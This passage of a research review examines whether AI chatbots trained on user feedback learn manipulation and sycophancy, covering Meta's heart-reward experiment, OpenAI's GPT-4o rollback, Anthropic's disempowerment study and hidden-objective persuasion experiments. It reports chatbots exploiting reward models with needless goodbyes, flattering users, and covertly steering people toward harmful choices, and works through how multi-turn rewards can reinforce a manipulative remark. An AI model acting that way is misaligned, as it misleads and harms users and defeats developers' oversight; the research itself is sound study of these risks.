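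The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to estimate the chance that a reply would receive a heart. Because hearts are rare, they oversampled replies that had received one until these made up a tenth of the data. They then compared the model's predictions with past live tests of ten chatbot versions, none trained directly to earn hearts. The average predicted score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the observed change in reactions. This makes the score a good way to compare ordinary versions before release. It is weaker evidence about versions trained to raise the score, because training can lead them to give replies that the reward model overrates.

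The researchers then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight on the heart reward. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
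| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Since nothing else differed, the extra hearts are good evidence that the new reward worked. The smaller gain is less certain. Its 95 percent interval runs from 0.7 to 18.7 percent, and the true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. This error matters less for the larger gain, whose interval of 18.7 to 37.4 percent is further from zero.

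Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4 and 16 percent, but percentages mean little here because the score was learned from comparisons, so only differences count. Under the standard formula for converting these differences into preferences, a drop of 0.25 means that Meta's annotators would favor the baseline's reply about 56 percent of the time. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both heart-trained versions. The researchers had noticed that the heart model sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to offset the problem.

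### Whether the goodbyes were manipulation

The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them well and said goodbye, then did much the same after each of the next few messages. Both heart-trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The user's decision to leave probably explains both the goodbye and the heart. The reward model apparently learned to score goodbyes highly even when nobody was leaving. This is a simpler exploit than manipulation: the chatbot gained reward from a mistake in the model that stood in for its users, without having to change what any user believed or wanted. (Chai's reward would have discouraged the same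 behavior, because a goodbye tends to end the chat.)

The goodbyes may not have received many real hearts either. Their share of replies rose by about two percentage points, and if the added ones also received hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for only about 2 points of the 28 percent increase.

Most of the increase must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone. It is harder to say whether that was manipulative. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may have just enjoyed a friendlier chatbot. But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so the training could reward warmth whether or not an answer was accurate. In one comparison, a user is having a bad day and both replies offer to listen. The baseline ends by asking what is on the user's mind, while the higher-scoring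 reply ends with reassurance and a list of resources.

Showing manipulation would require evidence that users gave more hearts because replies misled or harmed them, and Han and colleagues report no test of this. Their averages for each type of conversation also couldn't reveal harm confined to a few susceptible users, of the kind that targeting produced in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

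On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded that the model's behavior fell short of its expectations. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

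OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer account OpenAI published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

According to the second post, the update combined several changes, including to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence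 of a broad effect.

Before release, the update's scores on standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, and others were concerned about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

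OpenAI's trial with users was not an independent check on the model. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, preferences between answers, and usage, and thumbs ratings were also used as a reward in training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will tend to do well in any test that counts those ratings. OpenAI only partly acknowledges this weakness when it says that the trial lacked the right signals.

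OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions, offer some updates first to volunteers, and announce even subtle changes and their known limitations. In the earlier post, OpenAI had said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction." A longer horizon could either discourage flattery or reward slower kinds of influence.

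### Bundled changes and selective publication

The GPT-4o episode isn't enough to determine how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data, because OpenAI named three changes and reported no comparison of versions trained with some of them removed. Such a comparison would have to test the changes in combination, since a reward signal that is harmless alone may cause trouble when another change weakens the signal that restrained it. Meta's experiment had milder effects but is stronger evidence about cause, because only one weight varied.

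Companies also choose which results to publish and in how much detail. Meta removed the numbers from its chart of predicted and observed reactions. OpenAI explained its update after users had complained, and flattery is easier for users to notice than a concealed error such as the failed bookings in Williams and colleagues' simulation. The published cases show that real products can develop these problems, but not how often, because nobody outside the companies knows how many similar updates worked well or failed unnoticed.

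In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, written from July to December 2025. Users were still complaining of automatic praise and agreement months after the rollback. Some tested the chatbot by proposing deliberately bad business ideas, and others asked a rival product the same question. People dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation sometimes sought out affirming replies.

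The researchers found these posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the sample can't show how common the problem was or whether it had become rarer. Users' memories of particular versions may also be unreliable. One user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as overly agreeable, although the update that OpenAI withdrew came out in April.

### How users rated disempowering conversations

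Anthropic has access to both conversations with its chatbot Claude and users' ratings of them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A conversation had what the paper calls *disempowerment potential* if it could distort a user's beliefs, or if the user was handing over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution in some conversations, and in others wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word.

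Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. These estimates are rough. More than 95 percent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation the human didn't rate severe.

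Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations rated moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The pattern held across subject areas, so users giving more thumbs down to failed coding tasks can't alone explain it.

Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values. The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the classifier often identified these cases by expressions of regret. They still point to a problem for training, because a user who approves of a message before sending it may give a thumbs up, and that rating stays in the data if the message goes badly and the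 user never comes back to say so.

The comparison doesn't show that the disempowering parts of a conversation caused the good ratings. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users. The transcripts also can't show how much the chatbot changed anyone, which randomized studies are better suited to measure. Anthropic stresses that users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, and describes them as "not being passively manipulated." The therapy chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation similarly earned approval by endorsing what users already wanted to do.

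Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was spread over several months, and the people giving ratings may also have changed. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to any one cause, and the study doesn't show that training on thumbs ratings produced the behavior.

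The researchers tested whether a reward model would encourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness pick the best from samples of increasing size. If the reward model favored disempowering answers, it should have picked them more often as the samples grew, but their share did not change substantially. The reward model therefore did not show the preference for such answers that the thumbs ratings suggest, but it did little to discourage them either. The model that labeled the answers was sometimes inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

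## Measuring how far AI systems manipulate the people they talk to

Anthropic's transcripts couldn't show how much chatbots change their users. To measure this, researchers run experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots. They also have to decide what counts as manipulation, because a chatbot that corrects a user's mistake changes the user's beliefs too.

### Four criteria

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort the possible definitions by four criteria:

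- *Incentive*: influencing the person raises the reward the system gets in training.
- *Intent*: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. This implies nothing about whether it has a mind.
- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences.
- *Harm*: on one proposal, the person would have been better off overall if the system had not acted.

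A program that chooses math exercises can meet the criteria of incentive and intent, since it can have an incentive to change what students believe and may plan how to do it. It doesn't meet the criteria of covertness and harm, because the students know about the change, want it and benefit from it. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, the chatbot that reports a failed booking as a success meets the criteria of incentive, covertness and harm. Its intent is uncertain, since training can produce such replies without any planning.

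Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, though they don't settle on one definition. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't accept it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) also treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but warns that relying on it can backfire.

Other definitions depend on how the influence works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. By this definition, an attempt wrongs the person even if it fails. Graphic warnings about smoking are a hard case because they work on the emotions and may give people no new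 information, yet they don't clearly manipulate anyone.

A third kind of definition depends on hidden aims. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective that the user doesn't know about. This definition and the one based on reasoning can classify the same case differently. A chatbot that secretly aims to get a lonely user to call a friend has a hidden aim, even if it gives only honest reasons. A sales chatbot that announces its commission and then invents a deadline is trying to get around the buyer's reasoning, although its aim is in the open.

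### Scoring a model's words

The easiest tests to run look for manipulative tactics in what a model writes. In the public policy part of the Google DeepMind study, people in the UK, the US and India discussed a policy with Gemini 3 Pro, which had the covert goal of winning them over to one side. In one version, the model was also instructed to use specific manipulative cues, and in the other it was instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A second model checked the replies for eight cues, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of replies from the first version and 8.8 percent from the second. The control group read information cards instead of talking to a chatbot, so the study doesn't show how often an ordinary assistant would produce these cues.

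Such labels can be unreliable. When two members of Smith's team independently labeled 100 replies, their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was at most 0.11.

Labels are also weak predictors of a conversation's effect. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, a beneficial one, or none. The researchers scored the transcripts with several existing tests for manipulation, then compared the scores with how far each person's belief had moved on a 100-point scale. Nearly all the correlations were close to zero. The highest, 0.137, was for an overall rating of persuasiveness, which accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in how people ranked by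 belief change. Shen and colleagues point out that a test can still be good at finding deceptive language even if it can't predict belief change.

Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the change directly, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. This may be partly because the researchers also gave the models the starting ratings, and someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up.

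### Measuring changes in people

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how AI manipulation affects people's choices. They randomly assigned 233 people to financial or emotional decisions and to one of three assistants based on GPT-4o. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. When choosing a fitness tracker, for example, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with subscription fees that added up over time. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with the assistant.

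The neutral assistant had instructions to serve the user. The second had a hidden objective to steer the user toward a particular harmful option, and the third had the same objective plus a list of psychological tactics.

| | Neutral | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted to a harmful option, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shifted to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
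| Found the assistant helpful, financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the assistant helpful, emotional | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The differences in harmful shifts correspond to effect sizes (Cohen's $h$) of 0.64 to 0.68, where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8 and 62.3 percent for the first two financial figures, but the reported effect sizes match the table.) The neutral group is needed for comparison because some people moved to a harmful option even after talking to an assistant that was trying to help. The hidden objective therefore accounts for about 33 of the 61 percentage points in the financial decisions.

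The experiment by Sabour and colleagues shows that the list of tactics added little. They conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm without special tactics, but their second assistant also knew the participant's personality scores and was told to consider the vulnerabilities that went with them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a hidden objective alone would have worked as well. The decisions were also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by choosing badly.

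Akbulut and colleagues tested whether people would act on their new beliefs when they thought something real was at stake. The 10,101 participants in the nine studies could, for example, sign a petition, donate part of a bonus or invest it. The control group received information cards that favored one side, as the chatbot did, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided information.

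The results varied by subject. In public policy, both versions of the chatbot changed beliefs and increased willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did, but did not significantly change donations. In finance, both versions changed beliefs and made people more willing to invest their bonus. In health, neither version significantly changed what people did, and the version that was not told to use manipulative cues strengthened beliefs less than the cards did. The researchers suggest that the health cards may have been unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from other users.

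Results also differed by country. Participants in India were more likely than British and American participants to commit to an action in the health and policy studies, although their existing beliefs strengthened less often. A test that measures only beliefs could therefore give the wrong ranking of how strongly a chatbot affects behavior.

### Whether people notice

Few of Sabour and colleagues' participants mentioned a hidden motive, and in the emotional decisions the differences between groups could be due to chance. But the researchers hadn't asked about motives, so some participants may have had suspicions they didn't mention. Asking directly can lead to overreporting, because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, asking people whether a system influenced them can itself prompt them to say yes.

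Smith and colleagues tested the effect of pointing out a chatbot's manipulation to the people using it. All 488 participants sought advice from the same chatbot, which had a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk choices. For 238 of them, the interface started labeling manipulative replies after the chatbot's third message and could explain each tactic and its aim. The other 250 saw an ordinary chat window.

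Beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's aim without labels and 3.3 points with them, a difference of half a standard deviation ($d = 0.50$). People who saw the labels also rated the advice as more biased, at 5.55 instead of 4.30 on a seven-point scale ($d = 0.67$), and trusted the chatbot's intentions much less ($d = 0.84$).

The 15.3 points may overstate the chatbot's influence. Participants picked a topic from those they had rated lowest for belief and confidence, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people rate again, even if nothing has happened in between. This would affect both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

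A bigger limitation is that the study had no honest chatbot, so it couldn't test whether warnings also make people resist good advice, which a useful interface must avoid. The labels also came from the chatbot's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply. A real product wouldn't have that plan, and the researchers found no classifier reliable enough to replace it.

### Persuasion, manipulation and harm

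A model can use more manipulative tactics without persuading more people. In the Google DeepMind study, instructions to use manipulative cues more than tripled the share of replies that contained them, but in most comparisons did not significantly increase the effect on beliefs or behavior. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to shift people's beliefs or behavior in the intended direction, while those that maligned other groups or raised doubts about people's surroundings were more likely to. These correlations don't show that appeals to guilt backfire, because the model may have used them when a participant was already resisting.

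A model can also persuade without manipulating. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments may have caused some of the changes. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give an example of arguably beneficial persuasion. In one experiment, conversations with a chatbot reduced 2,190 people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later.

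Harm is the hardest part to measure, since researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to find out whether a chatbot would. In the Google DeepMind study, the chatbot argued for a policy with some people and against it with others, so a change of mind could leave someone better or worse informed. Sabour and colleagues decided in advance which options were harmful. Shen and colleagues' statements included the claim that AI can provide emotional or mental health support, which someone could come to believe for good reasons. These studies measure influence toward an outcome that the researchers chose, and whether that influence counts as harmful depends on the outcome they chose.

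### People may like the system that influences them

Most people in Sabour and colleagues' experiment found the manipulative assistants helpful. Helpfulness ratings gave some sign of the manipulation in the financial decisions, where the neutral assistant was rated higher. In the emotional decisions, nearly equal shares of people found the neutral assistant and the one with only a hidden objective helpful, so a developer looking only at those ratings would have missed that harmful shifts were more than three times as common with the hidden objective.

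People can even prefer the system that affects them more. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a Llama model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The study set the warmth by adjusting the model's internal activations, which gives more precise control than written instructions. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

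On 100-point scales, people rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones, but not significantly more helpful. They also reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. The engagement advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, while sadness at parting grew over the month. Four weeks of conversations did not detectably improve participants' psychological or social health. Training on ratings from first conversations would therefore overvalue warmth, as Kirk and colleagues conclude about short-term preferences in general. Extreme warmth was less appealing than moderate warmth, so such training might not make a model extremely warm.

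Attachment is not the same as manipulation, since participants could see that the model was friendly and some may have welcomed the connection. But the warm versions also simulated emotions and claimed to have lived experience, which could mislead people about what they were talking to. Sycophancy poses a similar problem, and Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that it can have manipulative effects.

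### What the experiments say about training

In all of these experiments except the study of warm and cold chatbots, the manipulation came from instructions given to the model. Sabour and colleagues' prompt included a scoring rule that awarded 100 points if the user chose the target option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. These points were only text in the prompt and were not used to train the model. The experiments therefore measure what a model can do when told to manipulate, and how people respond. They don't show whether training on feedback would produce the same behavior without instructions.

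Akbulut and colleagues treat the condition in which the model isn't told to use manipulative cues as a test of its more intrinsic tendency to manipulate. But the researchers still gave the model a covert goal, which ordinary training may never produce. Kirk and colleagues found that models released between 2023 and 2025 became more relationship-seeking, by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Feedback training that rewards warmth could explain this, but developers may also have chosen a warmer style on purpose.

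Of the training experiments, the one by Wen and colleagues came closest to combining the two kinds of evidence, because real people judged a model's answers from before and after RLHF. But these people were checking answers to someone else's questions rather than making decisions of their own.

A combined experiment could start with one model and train several copies, without telling any of them to influence anyone. One copy would learn from ratings people give right after a conversation, and another from ratings they give once they know how good the advice was. A third would train on the same conversations with the ratings shuffled, to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra training. Researchers would repeat each kind of training several times.

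The researchers would then stop training and randomly assign new participants to the copies. Participants would make decisions with a known best option, and another group would read neutral information instead. For each person, the researchers would record the chatbot's tactics, the person's choice before and after, and whether the person suspected the chatbot of having a motive. Each person would also give one rating before learning which option was best and another afterward.

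If the copy trained on immediate ratings led more people to bad options than the copy trained on shuffled ratings did, feedback would have caused the harmful influence. If people who chose badly rated the first copy highly at first and poorly after learning the truth, this would suggest that immediate ratings had rewarded their mistake. The copy trained on informed ratings would show whether better-informed feedback prevents the problem. The same design could test sycophancy if some participants began with a mistaken preference that the chatbot could endorse.

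Such an experiment would have to be large, because training might have a much weaker effect than direct instructions. If each person made one decision, researchers would need about 690 people per copy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in harmful choices from 28 to 35 percent. If only 2 percent of users were gameable, as in one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, each group would contain about 14 of them, too few to study separately. Researchers would have to deliberately recruit more of them, which conflicts with the usual safeguards. For example, Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical health conditions to protect them, but some of those people may be among the easiest to influence.

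## Whether longer horizons and stronger persuasion raise the risk

In most training experiments described so far, language models earned reward for a single reply or a very short conversation. Researchers now also train models on whole conversations, and recent models can persuade people more effectively than human experts can. Both developments could make manipulation more likely, but there is little direct evidence on how they combine.

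### From rating replies to rewarding conversations

Rating replies one at a time can discourage a model from asking questions. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply guesses what the user wants and supplies a program, while another first asks about the user's preferences. A judge that scores only how helpful the reply looks prefers the program, although the guesses turn out to be wrong.

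Wu and colleagues instead score a reply $m_j$ by the conversation it leads to:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j)=\mathbb{E}\left[R^*(\text{conversation so far},\ m_j,\ \text{simulated continuation})\right]$$

GPT-4o-mini, a language model, plays a user with a goal and continues the conversation for up to three more exchanges. $R^*$ is the score for the finished task plus a judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write. The question now scores much higher than the guess because it leads to a correct program.

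A company could lengthen the training horizon by rewarding return visits. Recommenders already do something similar, and two of the chatbot experiments came close. Chai rewarded longer chats. Han and colleagues used later activity to help choose which reaction to reward, but did not reward return visits directly.

### How a late reward reaches an early remark

Suppose a companion app earns a reward of 1 if the user comes back the next day and 0 otherwise. A user writes that a friend has canceled dinner. The chatbot's first reply either suggests calling the friend or says that the friend has probably never cared much. Three replies of ordinary small talk follow in either case. The training software samples eight such conversations, with these invented results:

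| First reply | Users who return | Users who don't | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests calling the friend | 1 | 3 | −0.25 |
| Says the friend never cared | 3 | 1 | +0.25 |

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each conversation's reward. The average here is 0.5, so a conversation gets +0.5 if the user returned and −0.5 if not. The method then applies that number to every reply in the conversation. The small talk follows both openings equally often, so its numbers average to zero. The remark about the friend has a positive average, so training makes it more likely.

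The software only has to track which openings came before return visits. Eight conversations are too few to rule out luck, but the same difference over thousands would be a reliable signal. If raters had judged only the first reply and preferred the suggestion to call, training on their ratings would have made the software suggest calling more often, not less.

Researchers can also adjust how much credit a turn receives for what happens later in the conversation. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) adds up emotion scores over a set number of future turns, with a discount factor. *EIBench* (2026) adds a reward for each turn that makes a simulated user less upset or more willing to engage, because standard GRPO cannot identify which turn improved or worsened the user's state. This makes both effective comfort and effective manipulation easier to learn.

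### What current methods reward

In research on emotional support, the reward is often the user's mood. The simulated user in *RLVER* (2025) updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply, and the final score becomes the reward. *MICA* (2026) represents a simulated user's unmet needs as a point in three dimensions and rewards each reply for moving that point toward zero. A model could earn either reward by understanding the user or by saying something comforting and false that the user believes. *RLVER* uses an explicit emotion score to avoid the reward hacking that affects opaque reward models. An explicit score is easier to inspect, but it can still reward false comfort.

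Other methods use ratings or task success. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) rewards an assistant for its average rating across a conversation, and tests ratings from both the simulated user and a separate judge. The judge reads the same conversation but doesn't have to share the beliefs the assistant has given the user. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a user simulator, then freezes it while the agent trains with it for task rewards. A frozen simulator's stated views can change within a conversation, but unlike a person, it doesn't become warier in later conversations after being misled.

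Most failures reported from such training are exploits of the simulator or the scoring model. *LOGIGEN* (2026) found that an agent trained with a very predictable simulated user kept earning high rewards while it became less competent at the task. A more varied simulator prevented the decline.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counseling model against a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. When they rewarded single replies, the share that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent. The researchers thought longer conversations might help, since the repetition would then appear in the reward model's input. They had the counseling model write up to four replies to a simulated patient and rewarded it for the average score. The reward kept rising, but an outside measure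 of counseling quality first improved and then declined, and habits such as asking several questions at once persisted.

None of this demonstrates manipulation, because the outside measures in these studies test quality or competence. A patient can find a formulaic counselor annoying without being misled. Williams and colleagues did look for harmful behavior in their ten-exchange runs, but training was too unstable for a firm conclusion.

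### Where the persuasion figures come from

Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that models become about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive with every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The figure comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In the experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues, most of them with models instructed to persuade them. The researchers compared people's opinions afterward with those of a control group.

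| Models compared | Points gained per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Open models given identical chat training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Models with their developers' own training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The first estimate best isolates the effect of scale, but most people use models of the kind in the last row, for which the study found no reliable trend. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the overall trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute.

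Bengio and colleagues cite some studies that found personalization effects of about 3 points and others that found small or no effects. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, which belong to the second group, giving the model information about the user added 0.43 points on average, and no method of doing so added more than 1. This is consistent with the targeting in Williams and colleagues' simulations, because the chatbot there benefited from knowing which users would reward harmful advice and didn't need to know which argument would persuade them.

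Bengio and colleagues also report larger effects when developers train models on whether people were convinced. In the 2025 experiments, the gain came from a separate reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict, from a conversation so far, how persuasive it would turn out to be. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies per turn, and the software sent the one with the best prediction. This added 2.3 points for open models and about 0.6 for developers' models, whose drafts may have varied less. Fine-tuning the open models on about 9,000 persuasive conversations brought no significant gain.

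Selecting replies for persuasion also reduced the share of the open models' claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points. The false claims may not be what made the replies persuasive, because when the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims in a conversation.

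### Against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with skilled people who could win cash prizes. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another test, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser by about 7 pence.

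The AI's advantage seems to come from how much text it writes. It wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced for about eight hours with a coaching tool. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much participants felt the partner had made things up.

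Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

### What the risk argument needs

These experiments measured persuasion but did not vary the training horizon, which is how far ahead training counts the effects of a model's output. Persuasiveness and training horizon are independent of each other and of the length of task a model can carry out. A model trained on automatic tests of its code may be able to work for hours on a program, but this training gives it no incentive to influence anyone, because persuasion cannot change a test result. Chai's reward model, by contrast, favored replies that kept people talking, although the chatbot only had to write one message at a time. The persuasive models changed people's minds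 because researchers had told them to, whatever training horizon their developers had used.

For the risk to grow, influence has to pay off within the training horizon. The ability to carry out long tasks isn't necessary, because a single remark about a friend can be enough. It matters for influence that takes many coordinated steps, such as researching someone and then writing to them over several weeks. The evidence for the necessary steps is uneven:

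| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training rewards people's later reactions | Documented for recommenders and for chatbots with simulated users |
| Models can change beliefs and choices | Measured in people, with models told to persuade |
| The change lasts until the reward arrives | Measured for political opinions, where most of the effect faded within months |
| Influence earns more than good work | Shown in simulations whose designers chose the payoffs; otherwise inferred |
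| Training finds the influence | Shown for short conversations with simulated users; inferred for long horizons |
| More capable models find it more often | Inferred |

Persuasion fades, which limits how much a very long horizon can add to the risk. Carroll and colleagues' horizon theorem assumes that nothing reverses a change in a person. If opinions drift back within months, a system rewarded for next year's opinions would have to keep persuading people. A companion app that talks to the same person every day could do this, but a chatbot that people consult once a year could not.

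### Reasons to doubt simple growth

A longer horizon can reveal the harm that influence causes. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators judged an AI consultant's advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences. Training on this feedback left users better off than training on immediate feedback, and their satisfaction stayed high. The benefit came from what the evaluators learned, so adding turns alone may not reproduce it, since someone who never discovers that a belief is false will probably rate the chatbot just as highly a month later.

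Training a model to look ahead also doesn't have to prolong conversations. In a study with 201 people, Wu and colleagues found that users of their model were 17.6 percent more satisfied and spent 10.4 percent less time than users of the original model. But their training penalized long conversations, which a reward for return visits would not do.

Whether a longer-term reward would discourage manipulation depends on the tactic. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) suggests that chatbots' manipulative responses to a goodbye may anger users, who might then stay briefly to complain. If so, a reward for the next message would encourage these responses, while a reward for returning next week might not. Other tactics may hold people for longer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real chat logs and found that messages expressing romantic interest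 predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. People who are already attached to a chatbot may exchange more of these messages, so the correlation doesn't show that romance kept them talking. A chatbot rewarded for longer conversations could still learn to favor such messages.

More capable models may also follow their developers' intentions better. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, larger open models with the same chat training made more accurate claims, but this pattern did not hold among developers' models. In one of the experiments, more than 30 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 points more than for the much older GPT-3.5. Greater ability therefore does not guarantee honesty when other parts of training discourage it. A model that understands its developer's wishes better may also predict better what a user will reward.

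Evaluators could improve along with the models they judge. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that tricks learned against a small judge model, such as excessive length and needless reassurance, worked less well on a much stronger one. But correcting known weaknesses may not be enough. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons to their reward model's training data to penalize the habits that the counselor had exploited. When they retrained the counselor, quality still rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new. They had more success with a second model that looked for new exploits during training and wrote penalties for them. Developers cannot upgrade users as they can a judge model, and users in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones.

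### What a scaling experiment would vary

Researchers could test whether the risk grows with capability by taking a small and a large model from one family and giving both the same chat training. They would then train some copies of each on ratings of single replies and others on rewards that arrive a week later, with the same amount of training and the same tools. If the argument is right, the longer horizon should increase harmful influence more in the large model.

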